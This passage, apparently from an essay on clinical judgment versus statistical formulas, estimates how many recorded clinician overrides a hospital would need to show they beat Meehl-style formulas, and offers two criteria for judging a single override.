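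Such a test needs many cases in each group. A hospital could follow Meehl's advice and record every override with its outcome. If clinicians are right in 60% of their disagreements with a formula, the hospital would need roughly 150 overrides for an 80% chance of showing that they do better than a coin toss. If a kind of exception occurs once in 2,000 cases, collecting 150 would take about 300,000 cases. Until then, the best way to judge a single override is to check whether it meets the two conditions that made the broken leg so clear: other people can verify the fact, and its effect is well understood.
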